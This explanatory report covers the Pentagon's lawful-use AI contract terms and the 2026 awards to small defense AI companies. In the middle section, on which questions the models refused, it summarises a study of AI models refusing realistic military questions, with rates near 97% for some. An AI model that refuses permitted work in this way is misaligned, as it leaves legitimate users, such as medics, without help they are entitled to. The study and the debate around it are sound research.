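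The policy that OpenAI released with the gpt-oss models is only a couple of sentences long and essentially asks users to obey the law. If that policy applies, OpenAI asks about the same of EdgeRunner as the Pentagon demands of its suppliers. If OpenAI's longer general policy applies instead, OpenAI would still struggle to enforce it, since it can't see what people do with a downloaded model or take the model back.

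Some open-weight licenses are stricter. Meta's policy for its Llama models forbids military uses, though in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national-security agencies and their contractors. A start-up that builds on Llama for military work therefore depends on Meta keeping that exception.

Open-weight models also reduce the power of every other supplier. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, published in March, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued that the Pentagon would have plenty of options even if no big technology company would sell to it. They wrote that it had already deployed dozens of open-weight models. These models were less capable than Claude, but a company can't stop the Pentagon from using them by refusing a contract.

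### Which questions the models refused

A model with a permissive license may still refuse to answer. FitzGerald and colleagues asked Army veterans, chiefly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write 221 questions without help from AI. The questions had to be realistic, common, and likely to trigger a refusal. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on them.

Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another AI model decided whether the response was a refusal, an evasive answer or an admission of ignorance. Blank responses went into a separate group. The results for some of the models were:

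| Model | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Evasive, blank or lacking information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 7.6 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 |

Claude answered about 103 of the 221 questions, and GPT 5.2 answered about nine. The Pentagon had removed Anthropic for restricting military use, while OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use standard. So accepting the Pentagon's terms doesn't guarantee that a company's public model will answer such questions.

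EdgeRunner's own 20B model did worse than GPT 5.2, answering 3.0 percent of the questions. The OpenAI model it was based on answered the same share, so EdgeRunner's military training had not reduced refusals. A company is unlikely to invent a result like that about its own product. A modified version answered 69.5 percent but was slightly less accurate on other military tasks.

EdgeRunner Medium's much better score may come largely from the Mistral model it was built on, but the researchers didn't test the original model, so we can't tell how much EdgeRunner's training contributed.

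The study doesn't show how often these models refuse soldiers in ordinary use. The veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse, and models would presumably refuse a soldier who wants help with a maintenance schedule much less often. The test also counts any response without a telltale refusal phrase as an answer, even if it is wrong or vague.

The settings also matter a great deal. One version of xAI's Grok answered 58.1 percent of the questions when it responded immediately but 16.6 percent when it reasoned first. With 221 questions, the standard error on a score near 50 percent is about 3.4 points, so chance could explain the order of DeepSeek R1 and EdgeRunner Medium but not the gap between Claude and GPT 5.2.

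EdgeRunner also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells military models and the paper concludes that the military needs models designed for it from the ground up. It tested public versions of the models, whereas the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov. Claude's blank responses, 12.8 percent of the total, probably came from a separate filter that a supplier could easily remove for a military customer. If all of them had been answers, Claude would have reached about 59 percent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave quite differently.

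Even with these reservations, the study supports a practical complaint. A medic or an intelligence analyst may have a good reason to ask about violence, and a refusal could delay them in an emergency. This complaint is a reason to adjust a model's training, but Anthropic could have supplied a model that answered all 221 questions and still kept its contractual ban on mass surveillance.

### Should the law be the only limit?

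The basic argument for the lawful-use standard is that Americans elect the president and Congress, who can change the law on war and surveillance, but don't elect the heads of AI companies. Shoker, who has doubts about the standard, agrees that democracy can't depend on the goodwill of chief executives. The Pentagon also has unusual needs. Schneier notes that it buys tanks and hand grenades, which don't come with ethical guardrails.

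Supporters also argue that a supplier's veto is dangerous during operations, because a commander may have no time to negotiate. This is a strong argument against unpredictable refusals and against a supplier that can switch off a model remotely. It is weaker against a written limit, because a planner who knows in advance that the contract for one tool excludes a certain use can have another tool ready.

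Opponents reply that "lawful" means whatever the government's lawyers say it means, at least until a court disagrees. Dorsey and colleagues call this the fundamental question of the dispute. They add that the US government has resisted new rules for military AI, so existing law leaves a lot undecided. Shoker gives two examples. The Bush administration's lawyers wrote memos that justified torture, and the Obama administration left certain civilians out of its count of people killed by drone strikes.

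Both sides are partly right, and which argument is stronger depends on the use.

### A surveillance case: buying data on Americans

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a year of ten million Americans' messages and browsing records from data brokers. It uses a language model to read everything and score each person's loyalty to the government.

Much of this may be legal. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the government can analyze purchased data however it likes, except for certain cell phone location records that the Supreme Court protected in 2018. That is probably too sweeping, because internal rules also restrict what intelligence staff may do with information about Americans. But the executive branch can change those rules without asking Congress.

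Until recently, the labor needed to read people's messages protected their privacy better than the law did. If 10 million people had each sent 1,000 messages and an analyst needed five seconds per message, reading them all would take nearly 14 million hours, or a year's work for about 7,000 people. A language model removes the need for that labor. A small model on the agency's own servers might be enough, since judging one short message doesn't take much ability.

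The case for the lawful-use standard looks weak here. No operation depends on getting a loyalty score within 90 seconds, so a supplier's veto wouldn't endanger any. The democratic argument isn't very convincing either, because Congress never voted for such a program and only failed to forbid something that was impractical when it wrote the law.

Trump's June memorandum offers little protection because it forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties.

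It is much less clear that a supplier could stop the program. A contractual ban would make the program a breach of contract, and officials who take contracts seriously might drop it. But a company like EdgeRunner, whose product runs offline, would probably never find out about a breach. Refusals might not help either, because the agency could ask about one message at a time and each request would look harmless. Schneier wants Congress to pass new restrictions, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used.

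### A weapons case: a drone that loses its link

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a mobile missile launcher. The enemy jams the drone's radio. A model on board searches the area, picks out a vehicle that looks like the launcher and attacks it without a person approving the target.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, probably allows this, since the commander decided to launch the drone. The government has called the directive's standard of "appropriate" human judgment "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. The law of war would still require the attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm. But Dorsey and colleagues say it is unresolved how those rules apply to targets that software selects.

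Anthropic's terms would have banned this use of Claude. OpenAI's cloud-only rule would also prevent it, since the model has to run on the drone. EdgeRunner's and webAI's products run without a connection, and neither company has announced a rule against putting them in weapons. The military would probably choose a specialized vision system over a language model for this job.

The Pentagon's argument is much stronger here than in the surveillance case. If the drone waits for permission, the launcher may fire or drive away. The Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down incoming missiles without human help, since the 1980s. A supplier that banned all autonomous weapons would rule out purely defensive ones too.

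The main objection is that the model may make a mistake, such as taking a fuel truck for a launcher, that nobody can correct before the strike. The Pentagon could test for such mistakes and would want to know the results, so a supplier might do more good by telling it exactly where the model fails than by banning the use forever.

The deeper concern in Astral Codex Ten is that soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as an order to fire on protesters, but a fully robotic force would not. This argument is about replacing an army, so it is a weaker objection to a single drone hunting a launcher.

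The rules can also change after a company has signed. The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. A company that agreed to "lawful operational use" in May would have had to accept whatever the new version allowed. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, including the January 2023 directive. The anonymous writers doubt that this would protect OpenAI from later changes, because another clause allows "all lawful purposes" without giving a date. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the small companies sought similar protection.

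A new directive might not settle much. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress could impose firmer rules, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a first step in the Senate.

### The July deadline and the October guidance

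Hegseth's deadline for the standard "any lawful use" language was 8 July 2026. In February the Pentagon had not yet released the language, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). There is still no public sign of a standard department-wide clause.

The Pentagon had obtained similar promises from its biggest suppliers before the deadline. But its agreement with OpenAI used the phrase "all lawful purposes" and the May announcement used "lawful operational use," which suggests that negotiators were not working from one text. They may have added a standard clause to other contracts without publishing it. So it is unclear whether the department met the deadline, especially for small contracts.

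The guidance that the Pentagon issued on 20 October covers a separate matter, the administration's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Under these rules, which come from an executive order of July 2025, a language model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

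John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, sent the guidance to the armed services and several commands with three templates. The first helps the requesting office decide how much information to demand, the second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third provides language for the contract. Offices must comply with the White House rules, but each can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of the purchase.

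For a small company, most of the work would be paperwork. The Pentagon must get enough information to judge whether the model complies, and the guidance accepts that companies closer to the original developer can provide more. EdgeRunner can document the military questions and answers it used for training, but it knows far less about how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b.

The requirement might not reach the most sensitive contracts. The White House document behind it, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told agencies to add such terms to new purchases of language models and, where practicable, to existing contracts. It also gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules, seven months before Tenaglia's memorandum. But Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists exceptions for the Pentagon's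 national-security systems and for models that agencies acquire under free, open-source licenses. If the Pentagon kept the national-security exception, EdgeRunner's work on secret networks could fall outside the rules. The open-source exception probably wouldn't help EdgeRunner, since it charges for its product.

The closest thing to a public lawful-use clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing catalogs for the whole government, including the military. A draft clause in GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would have given agencies an irrevocable license to use a company's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract.

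GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains that the clause overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. A start-up selling through GSA therefore could not rely on a conflicting usage policy on its website. The clause also binds subcontractors that develop or run the model, and the main contractor must report a serious violation within 72 hours.

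### Whether a small company could refuse

A small company can refuse the Pentagon's terms before it signs, though it usually loses the sale. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues, in an article excerpted in Briefly's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts*, that how much a company can negotiate depends on how the Pentagon is buying, the type of contract and the agreed terms. An OTA leaves more room to negotiate than most contracts because many of the standard rules don't apply. But Hegseth's order for "any lawful use" language makes no exception for small suppliers.

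Refusing after the work has started is riskier. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the June memorandum as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, reads it as covering only companies that do this repeatedly.

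The narrower reading is closer to the text. The White House memorandum applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, and it doesn't mention usage terms. A start-up that asks for a limit once and then gives way has shown no such pattern. But an official could argue that a contractual ban lets a company "prevent use" of a system. The order also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year, but seems unlikely to do so for a company it could easily replace.

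Subcontractors already face demands that they didn't negotiate. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, reported in July that contractors were receiving letters asking them to certify whether they used Anthropic's products on covered work. Some letters were so badly worded that a company could arguably give either answer. Large contractors were sending subcontractors longer questionnaires, which also asked whether anything they delivered relied on Anthropic's technology. A small company that had built a feature on Claude would have to disclose the feature and probably replace it.

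Smaller companies also have financial reasons to accept the terms. Anthropic could afford to give up its Pentagon contract, and doing so could gain it admirers among its other customers. Smack's known customers are all military, so losing them could end the company. Its investors also funded it expecting it to sell to the armed forces.

A small company has more freedom over what it builds. The lawful-use standard governs what the Pentagon may do with a product and doesn't oblige the supplier to make a different one. Smack could keep selling software that proposes plans to officers and decline to build anything that fires a weapon. Even then, another contractor could link Omega's plans to a weapon through the open interfaces that the Department of War memorandum requires.

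## What the small companies had won by December 2026

By early December 2026, eight months after Reuters reported the rush to small suppliers, neither Smack nor EdgeRunner had announced a production contract. Smack had raised a lot of money and signed another prototype agreement, and EdgeRunner had got the security approval it wanted. The largest new awards to small AI companies went to other companies, which sold software for logistics, wargaming and flying.

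### Smack's new funding

In mid-August Smack announced that it had raised $61 million in a round led by the venture firms Costanoa Ventures and First In. Smack Technologies' *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B to Bring Intelligent Autonomy* (2026) puts the company's total funding at over $90 million, almost three times what it had in March. Smack didn't disclose its valuation. According to Stone, the company had grown from 19 employees in April to 51 and planned to have about 85 by the end of the year.

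Much of the money was for Alpha, the forearm display, which is further from a sale than Omega, the planning software. Smack told Stone that it wanted 10 to 20 prototypes within six months. Two weeks later, Markoff gave a slower schedule in an interview for *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (Terrill, 2026). He expected a working prototype within a year and thought contracts for the device could follow within two years. Smack had been developing the device for only about four months, so it began after the break with Anthropic.

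### Another prototype, and no sign of Marine Corps production

On 26 October, DefenseScoop reported that U.S. Special Operations Command had signed an OTA with Smack worth up to $7.5 million. The command will try Omega for planning joint campaigns, in which several services fight together. Markoff had said in April that the command was interested almost immediately after the break, and this agreement is the clearest case of interest from that spring leading to a contract.

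It is still a prototype contract. DefenseScoop describes Smack's earlier deals with the Marines, Air Force and Navy as prototype contracts too, including the two that Smack announced in July. Smack did not disclose either contract's value, but it told Stone that together they were worth "more than seven figures". Literally, that means at least $10 million, but people often use the phrase loosely for anything above $1 million.

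Markoff told DefenseScoop that he expected Omega to go into production in several services "in the coming months". So the Marine Corps had probably not moved to production by late October, and there appears to be no public record of it doing so since. A large production contract would be hard to miss, because the Pentagon normally publishes a daily list of contracts worth $7.5 million or more and Smack would have good reason to announce one. But the list often leaves out OTAs, and a small first order could have gone unreported.

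The Marine Corps may not be late. It budgeted for production in fiscal year 2027, which ends on 30 September 2027, so a contract signed next summer would still meet the original plan. But in April Markoff said the Marines wanted to know how fast production could begin in 2026, and with a few weeks of the year left, no one has announced a production contract. The Marines may still have met the other goal he mentioned, which was to have the prototype ready for operations.

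### EdgeRunner's approval and its missing prices

EdgeRunner received its IL6 security authorization sooner than expected. In April the company said the military had told it that it could reach IL6 within three months. The Navy granted the authorization on 1 June, 53 days after that report. Saltsman credited the "urgency and execution" of the Navy's information warfare center. EdgeRunner also announced that the Navy had added its software to the Navy's registry of approved applications, where Navy and Marine Corps offices can find it.

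Approval doesn't oblige anyone to buy the software, and the announcement mentions no order or dollar amount. EdgeRunner's talks with the Navy in the spring about work on submarines and warships may have led to purchases, but none is on record.

The Space Force did give EdgeRunner a contract, announced in April, for six months of installing the platform and building AI agents, so the work should have ended around October. EdgeRunner doesn't appear to have announced an extension or a larger follow-on, and it never published the price. Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that hired EdgeRunner, also paid for two prototypes in a separate intelligence program. Its *Space Force advances decisive edge in a contested domain* gives their values as $499,828 and $1.43 million. EdgeRunner's contract may have been about that size, but this is a guess from two examples.

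It is even less clear what Army special forces bought. EdgeRunner had agreements with Special Operations Command and with the school that trains Army special forces, but no prices are public. The users may have paid nothing, since EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Announces New Military Agents in Public Beta* (2025) offered anyone in the department free use of the company's agents for logistics, combat medicine and combat arms.

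The company also worked with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center on a new open-weight model, EdgeRunner-Camo, which they announced on 18 August. They trained it on Army data, some of it from the center's own chatbot, CamoGPT. On six new tests of Army tasks, it reduced errors by up to 37 percent, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. That figure is the best of the six results, and the partners wrote the tests themselves. They did not mention any payment. They also plan to put the model on systems other than EdgeRunner's, so the Army may be able to benefit from the work without buying EdgeRunner's platform.

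Investors were reportedly calling in April, but EdgeRunner doesn't seem to have raised money since May 2025, when it closed a $12 million round that brought its total to $17.5 million. Smack has raised about five times as much. EdgeRunner may not have wanted to sell more of the company, or it may have raised a round it hasn't announced.

### Second Front and webAI

Second Front Systems expanded its business but published no new sales figures. On 19 May it announced, without giving the deal's value, that its platform, Game Warden, would run on the Air Force's Unclassified, Secret and Top Secret cloud systems. That spring Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, obtained the federal government's highest level of cloud approval for unclassified data through Second Front. Cohere is the kind of customer that Second Front's chief executive, Sweatt, said was turning to him, but such reviews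 take so long that Cohere had probably started before the break.

Second Front has one large contract on record. The Air Force raised the contract's ceiling from $4.95 million to $100 million well before the dispute with Anthropic. According to Defense Daily, the Air Force committed no money when it raised the ceiling.

webAI has the largest new award with a published amount among the companies in the spring coverage, the $14.5 million that the Army gave it in October under Project Aria. That is almost twice the most Smack can receive from Special Operations Command. In March, webAI had announced only that it was joining the program, so the company went from being a partner to having a funded award in about seven months. The Army had planned Project Aria before the break, so the loss of Claude can explain at most the speed or size of the award.

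### Small companies that won larger awards

Rune Technologies won the biggest contract. Its software, TyrOS, predicts what supplies a unit will need and suggests how to deliver them, and it can run without a constant connection. On 16 June the Army awarded Rune a fixed-price contract with a $99 million ceiling, running to June 2031. The Department of War's *Contracts for June 16, 2026* (2026) lists Rune as a small business and records only one bid. The Army is buying a finished product that any of its units can order, though the notice doesn't use the word "production".

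Code Metal, a Boston company with 123 employees, translates old software into newer programming languages and checks that the result works. It won an $80 million OTA to modernize WarMatrix, the Pentagon's wargaming system, after receiving $17 million for a first usable version. *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* (Fore, 2026) reported that the process took less than 12 months. Peter Morales, Code Metal's chief executive, said he had "never seen them move this fast". The company is small by headcount, but investors had valued it at $1.25 billion in February, before the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

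Special Operations Command awarded Beacon AI a four-year, $50 million contract on 14 April. Beacon's software combines data on weather, routes and the pilot's actions to help pilots decide faster, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Contract Will Give Military Pilots Access to More AI* (2026). The award came less than seven weeks after the break, and the command had probably started preparing a four-year contract before the break.

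The table below excludes Striveworks, which sells tools for building and monitoring AI models, because its $70 million agreement predates the break. OrangeSlices AI's *DoW awards $70M IDIQ to AIOps leader Striveworks* (2026) includes a contract record added on 15 January, six weeks before the break. Striveworks (2026) announced the agreement on 15 April, six days after the Reuters story, so it could easily be mistaken for part of the rush. The agreement would give up to 950,000 defense personnel access to the company's technology.

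### Scale AI and Agile Defense

Two much larger or more established companies also won big agreements. On 6 May the Pentagon's CDAO raised the ceiling of its agreement with Scale AI from $100 million to $500 million. Scale prepares the data that AI models learn from, and the agreement also covers building models and supplying engineers to any part of the department. *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* (Harris, 2026) explains that demand had exceeded the original ceiling.

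Scale AI is a poor guide to the prospects of a company like Smack, because Meta is one of its backers and it already had a production agreement in September 2025, five months before the break. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) quotes Dan Tadross, who runs the company's public-sector business, as saying the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of that agreement. The larger deal is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted more AI work, but Scale AI didn't have to get past the prototype stage in 2026 to benefit.

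Agile Defense, a long-established services contractor, announced a $100 million OTA in July to support the commands that defend North America. *Agile Defense Lands $100M OTA for Workforce AI Tool* (Jamison, 2026) describes trainers and engineers who will work beside military staff and teach them to use AI systems, including Palantir's Maven. Agile mainly sells skilled people who help the military use other companies' software. It also has a contract worth up to $118 million with the immigration service and a $145 million award from the FBI, so it already had the staff and federal contracting experience that a start-up lacks.

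### The awards side by side

The dates below are those of the award or its first public report.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Buyer | Contract type | Ceiling or amount | Prototype or production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner | 6 April | Space Force | Fixed-price, six months | Not published | Not stated |
| Beacon AI | 14 April | Special Operations Command | Four-year contract | $50 million | Not stated |
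| Rune | 16 June | Army | Fixed-price, funded by each order | $99 million | Production, in effect |
| Smack | July | Joint Fires Network and Marine Corps Warfighting Lab | Two prototype contracts | Not published | Prototype |
| Code Metal | 14 August | Pentagon | OTA | $80 million | Follows a first usable version |
| webAI | October | Army | Project Aria award | $14.5 million | Unclear |
| Smack | 26 October | Special Operations Command | OTA | $7.5 million | Prototype |
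| *For comparison:* Scale AI | 6 May | CDAO | OTA | $500 million, up from $100 million | Production |
| *For comparison:* Agile Defense | 15 July | Commands defending North America | OTA | $100 million | Prototype |

Smack's two July contracts may be the ones it had already claimed in March, so they are not necessarily new business.

Agile's agreement shows that a prototype deal can be large. The Pentagon was prepared to spend up to $100 million to test a way of training its staff, more than 13 times the limit on Omega's trial. Smack's position therefore reflects how much its customers were willing to risk on it, as well as the stage it had reached.

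### What a ceiling is worth

Smack, the best-known start-up in the April story, won $7.5 million. That is 3.75 percent of the $200 million ceiling on the 2025 agreement with Anthropic, which the Pentagon later dropped, and 1.5 percent of Scale's $500 million.

But these percentages compare spending limits, not actual spending. If the Pentagon had ordered $7.5 million of work from Anthropic and Special Operations Command had spent the full amount of Smack's agreement, the two companies would have earned the same revenue.

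The better figure is the amount obligated, which is the money the government has legally committed. The January record for Striveworks shows a total value of $70 million and an obligation of $0. The Army hadn't yet promised to buy anything, although it could place orders later.

Rune has contracts of both kinds. OrangeSlices AI's *Rune secures Army Applications Laboratory (AAL) PORTAL* includes the record of a small research contract from early 2026, for which the Army obligated the full $1,999,031.95. Other parts of the department can also order through the $99 million contract, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Rune Technologies Wins $99 Million U.S. Army Contract*. The funding for that contract depends on each later order, so when Rune announced it, the smaller contract may have had more money committed to it.

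A high ceiling is still valuable. Once the Army has negotiated the price and terms, a unit that wants TyrOS can order it without a new competition. That saves months, but the unit has to pay for it from its own budget.

### What keeps companies at the prototype stage

Pete Modigliani and Matt MacGregor, who write a newsletter on defense buying, argue that sustaining obsolete systems leaves too little money for modern ones, according to a March summary in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Issue 274* (2026). They are campaigning for reform, but Smack's experience fits their argument. The company delivered a successful prototype in October 2025 to a service that had no production money for it until fiscal 2027.

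The Pentagon's Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT) program is meant to fill this gap. It pays for a first production run when a product is ready before the regular budget can cover it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported in May that the drone maker Darkhive had received $49.7 million, the program's largest award so far. An award of that size would transform Smack's or EdgeRunner's finances, but neither company has announced one.

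A company that sells to several services may also have to run a separate trial for each. Smack has had prototype contracts with three services, each for a different kind of planning, and is now starting again with Special Operations Command. Success with one customer doesn't mean the next has a budget for the product, and a company can win many prototype contracts without getting closer to a large order.

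Companies also have to repeat work to get security approval. Second Front promotes its Air Force deal as a way for companies to move software between networks without starting the security process "from scratch", which suggests that many still have to. EdgeRunner worked for the Space Force at IL5 on one system, and its Navy approval is for IL6 on another.

In April Reuters called higher security levels the gateway to the largest military contracts. EdgeRunner has had IL6 approval for six months without announcing such a contract. Six months is short by Pentagon standards, so the approval may still lead to one, but it clearly wasn't the last obstacle.

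Another difficulty for small companies is that large contractors usually lead the big programs. When the Army's new command system moved from prototyping to delivery in June, the Army put Anduril, a weapons company valued in the tens of billions of dollars, in charge of the system's common data layer. Anduril's partners are Palantir and a smaller software company, Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). EdgeRunner had worked on the program with Lockheed Martin, which led a different team. Rune had joined both teams, so it was less exposed to the Army's choice between them.

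This also makes small companies' sales harder to see. If a large contractor pays a start-up for part of a system, the public notice may name only the large contractor. The table could therefore be missing some production work, though a start-up would normally want to advertise it.

Rune got past these obstacles unusually quickly. Its research contract was supposed to fund an 18-month trial with the 1st Cavalry Division, but the Army signed the $99 million contract about four months after the research award appeared in public records. The Army already knew the product from exercises with several divisions. Logistics software is also relatively easy to check, which may have helped. A unit can compare its forecast fuel use with the fuel it burned, but nobody can check Omega's plan for a major war that way.

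### Investors' money and military orders

Reports of demand for military AI often mix military orders with investments. The military pays a company for a product, while investors pay for a share of its future profits and expect to lose their money if the orders don't come. Smack's August round therefore shows that investors expected large sales, but not that the military had placed the orders. The investors had probably seen contracts and spoken to customers that the public has no access to.

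The gap between investment and Pentagon revenue is wide across the industry. Venture firms put a record $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026. The 15 most highly valued defense start-ups, including Anduril, tripled their Pentagon contract revenue between fiscal 2022 and 2025 but still received less than 1 percent of the department's contract dollars, according to Fore and the newsletter issue *Headlines*. The Pentagon has recently spent more than $400 billion a year on contracts, so 1 percent is a little over $4 billion. Investors put in several times that amount in three months, but spread it over far more than 15 companies.

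A company can win a contract before or after it raises money from investors. Darkhive already had a $49.7 million contract, which helped justify the $30 million it raised, and it planned to use the investment to fulfill the contract. Smack raised $61 million and signed a $7.5 million agreement two months later.

Smack depends on its investors to pay its staff. If each of its 51 employees costs roughly $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and office space, the company would spend almost $13 million a year on staff, and the whole Special Operations Command agreement would cover about seven months of that. With 85 employees, it would cover about four. Smack has raised enough to cover these costs for several years while it waits for the Marine Corps, but its hiring reflects investors' expectations rather than military purchases.
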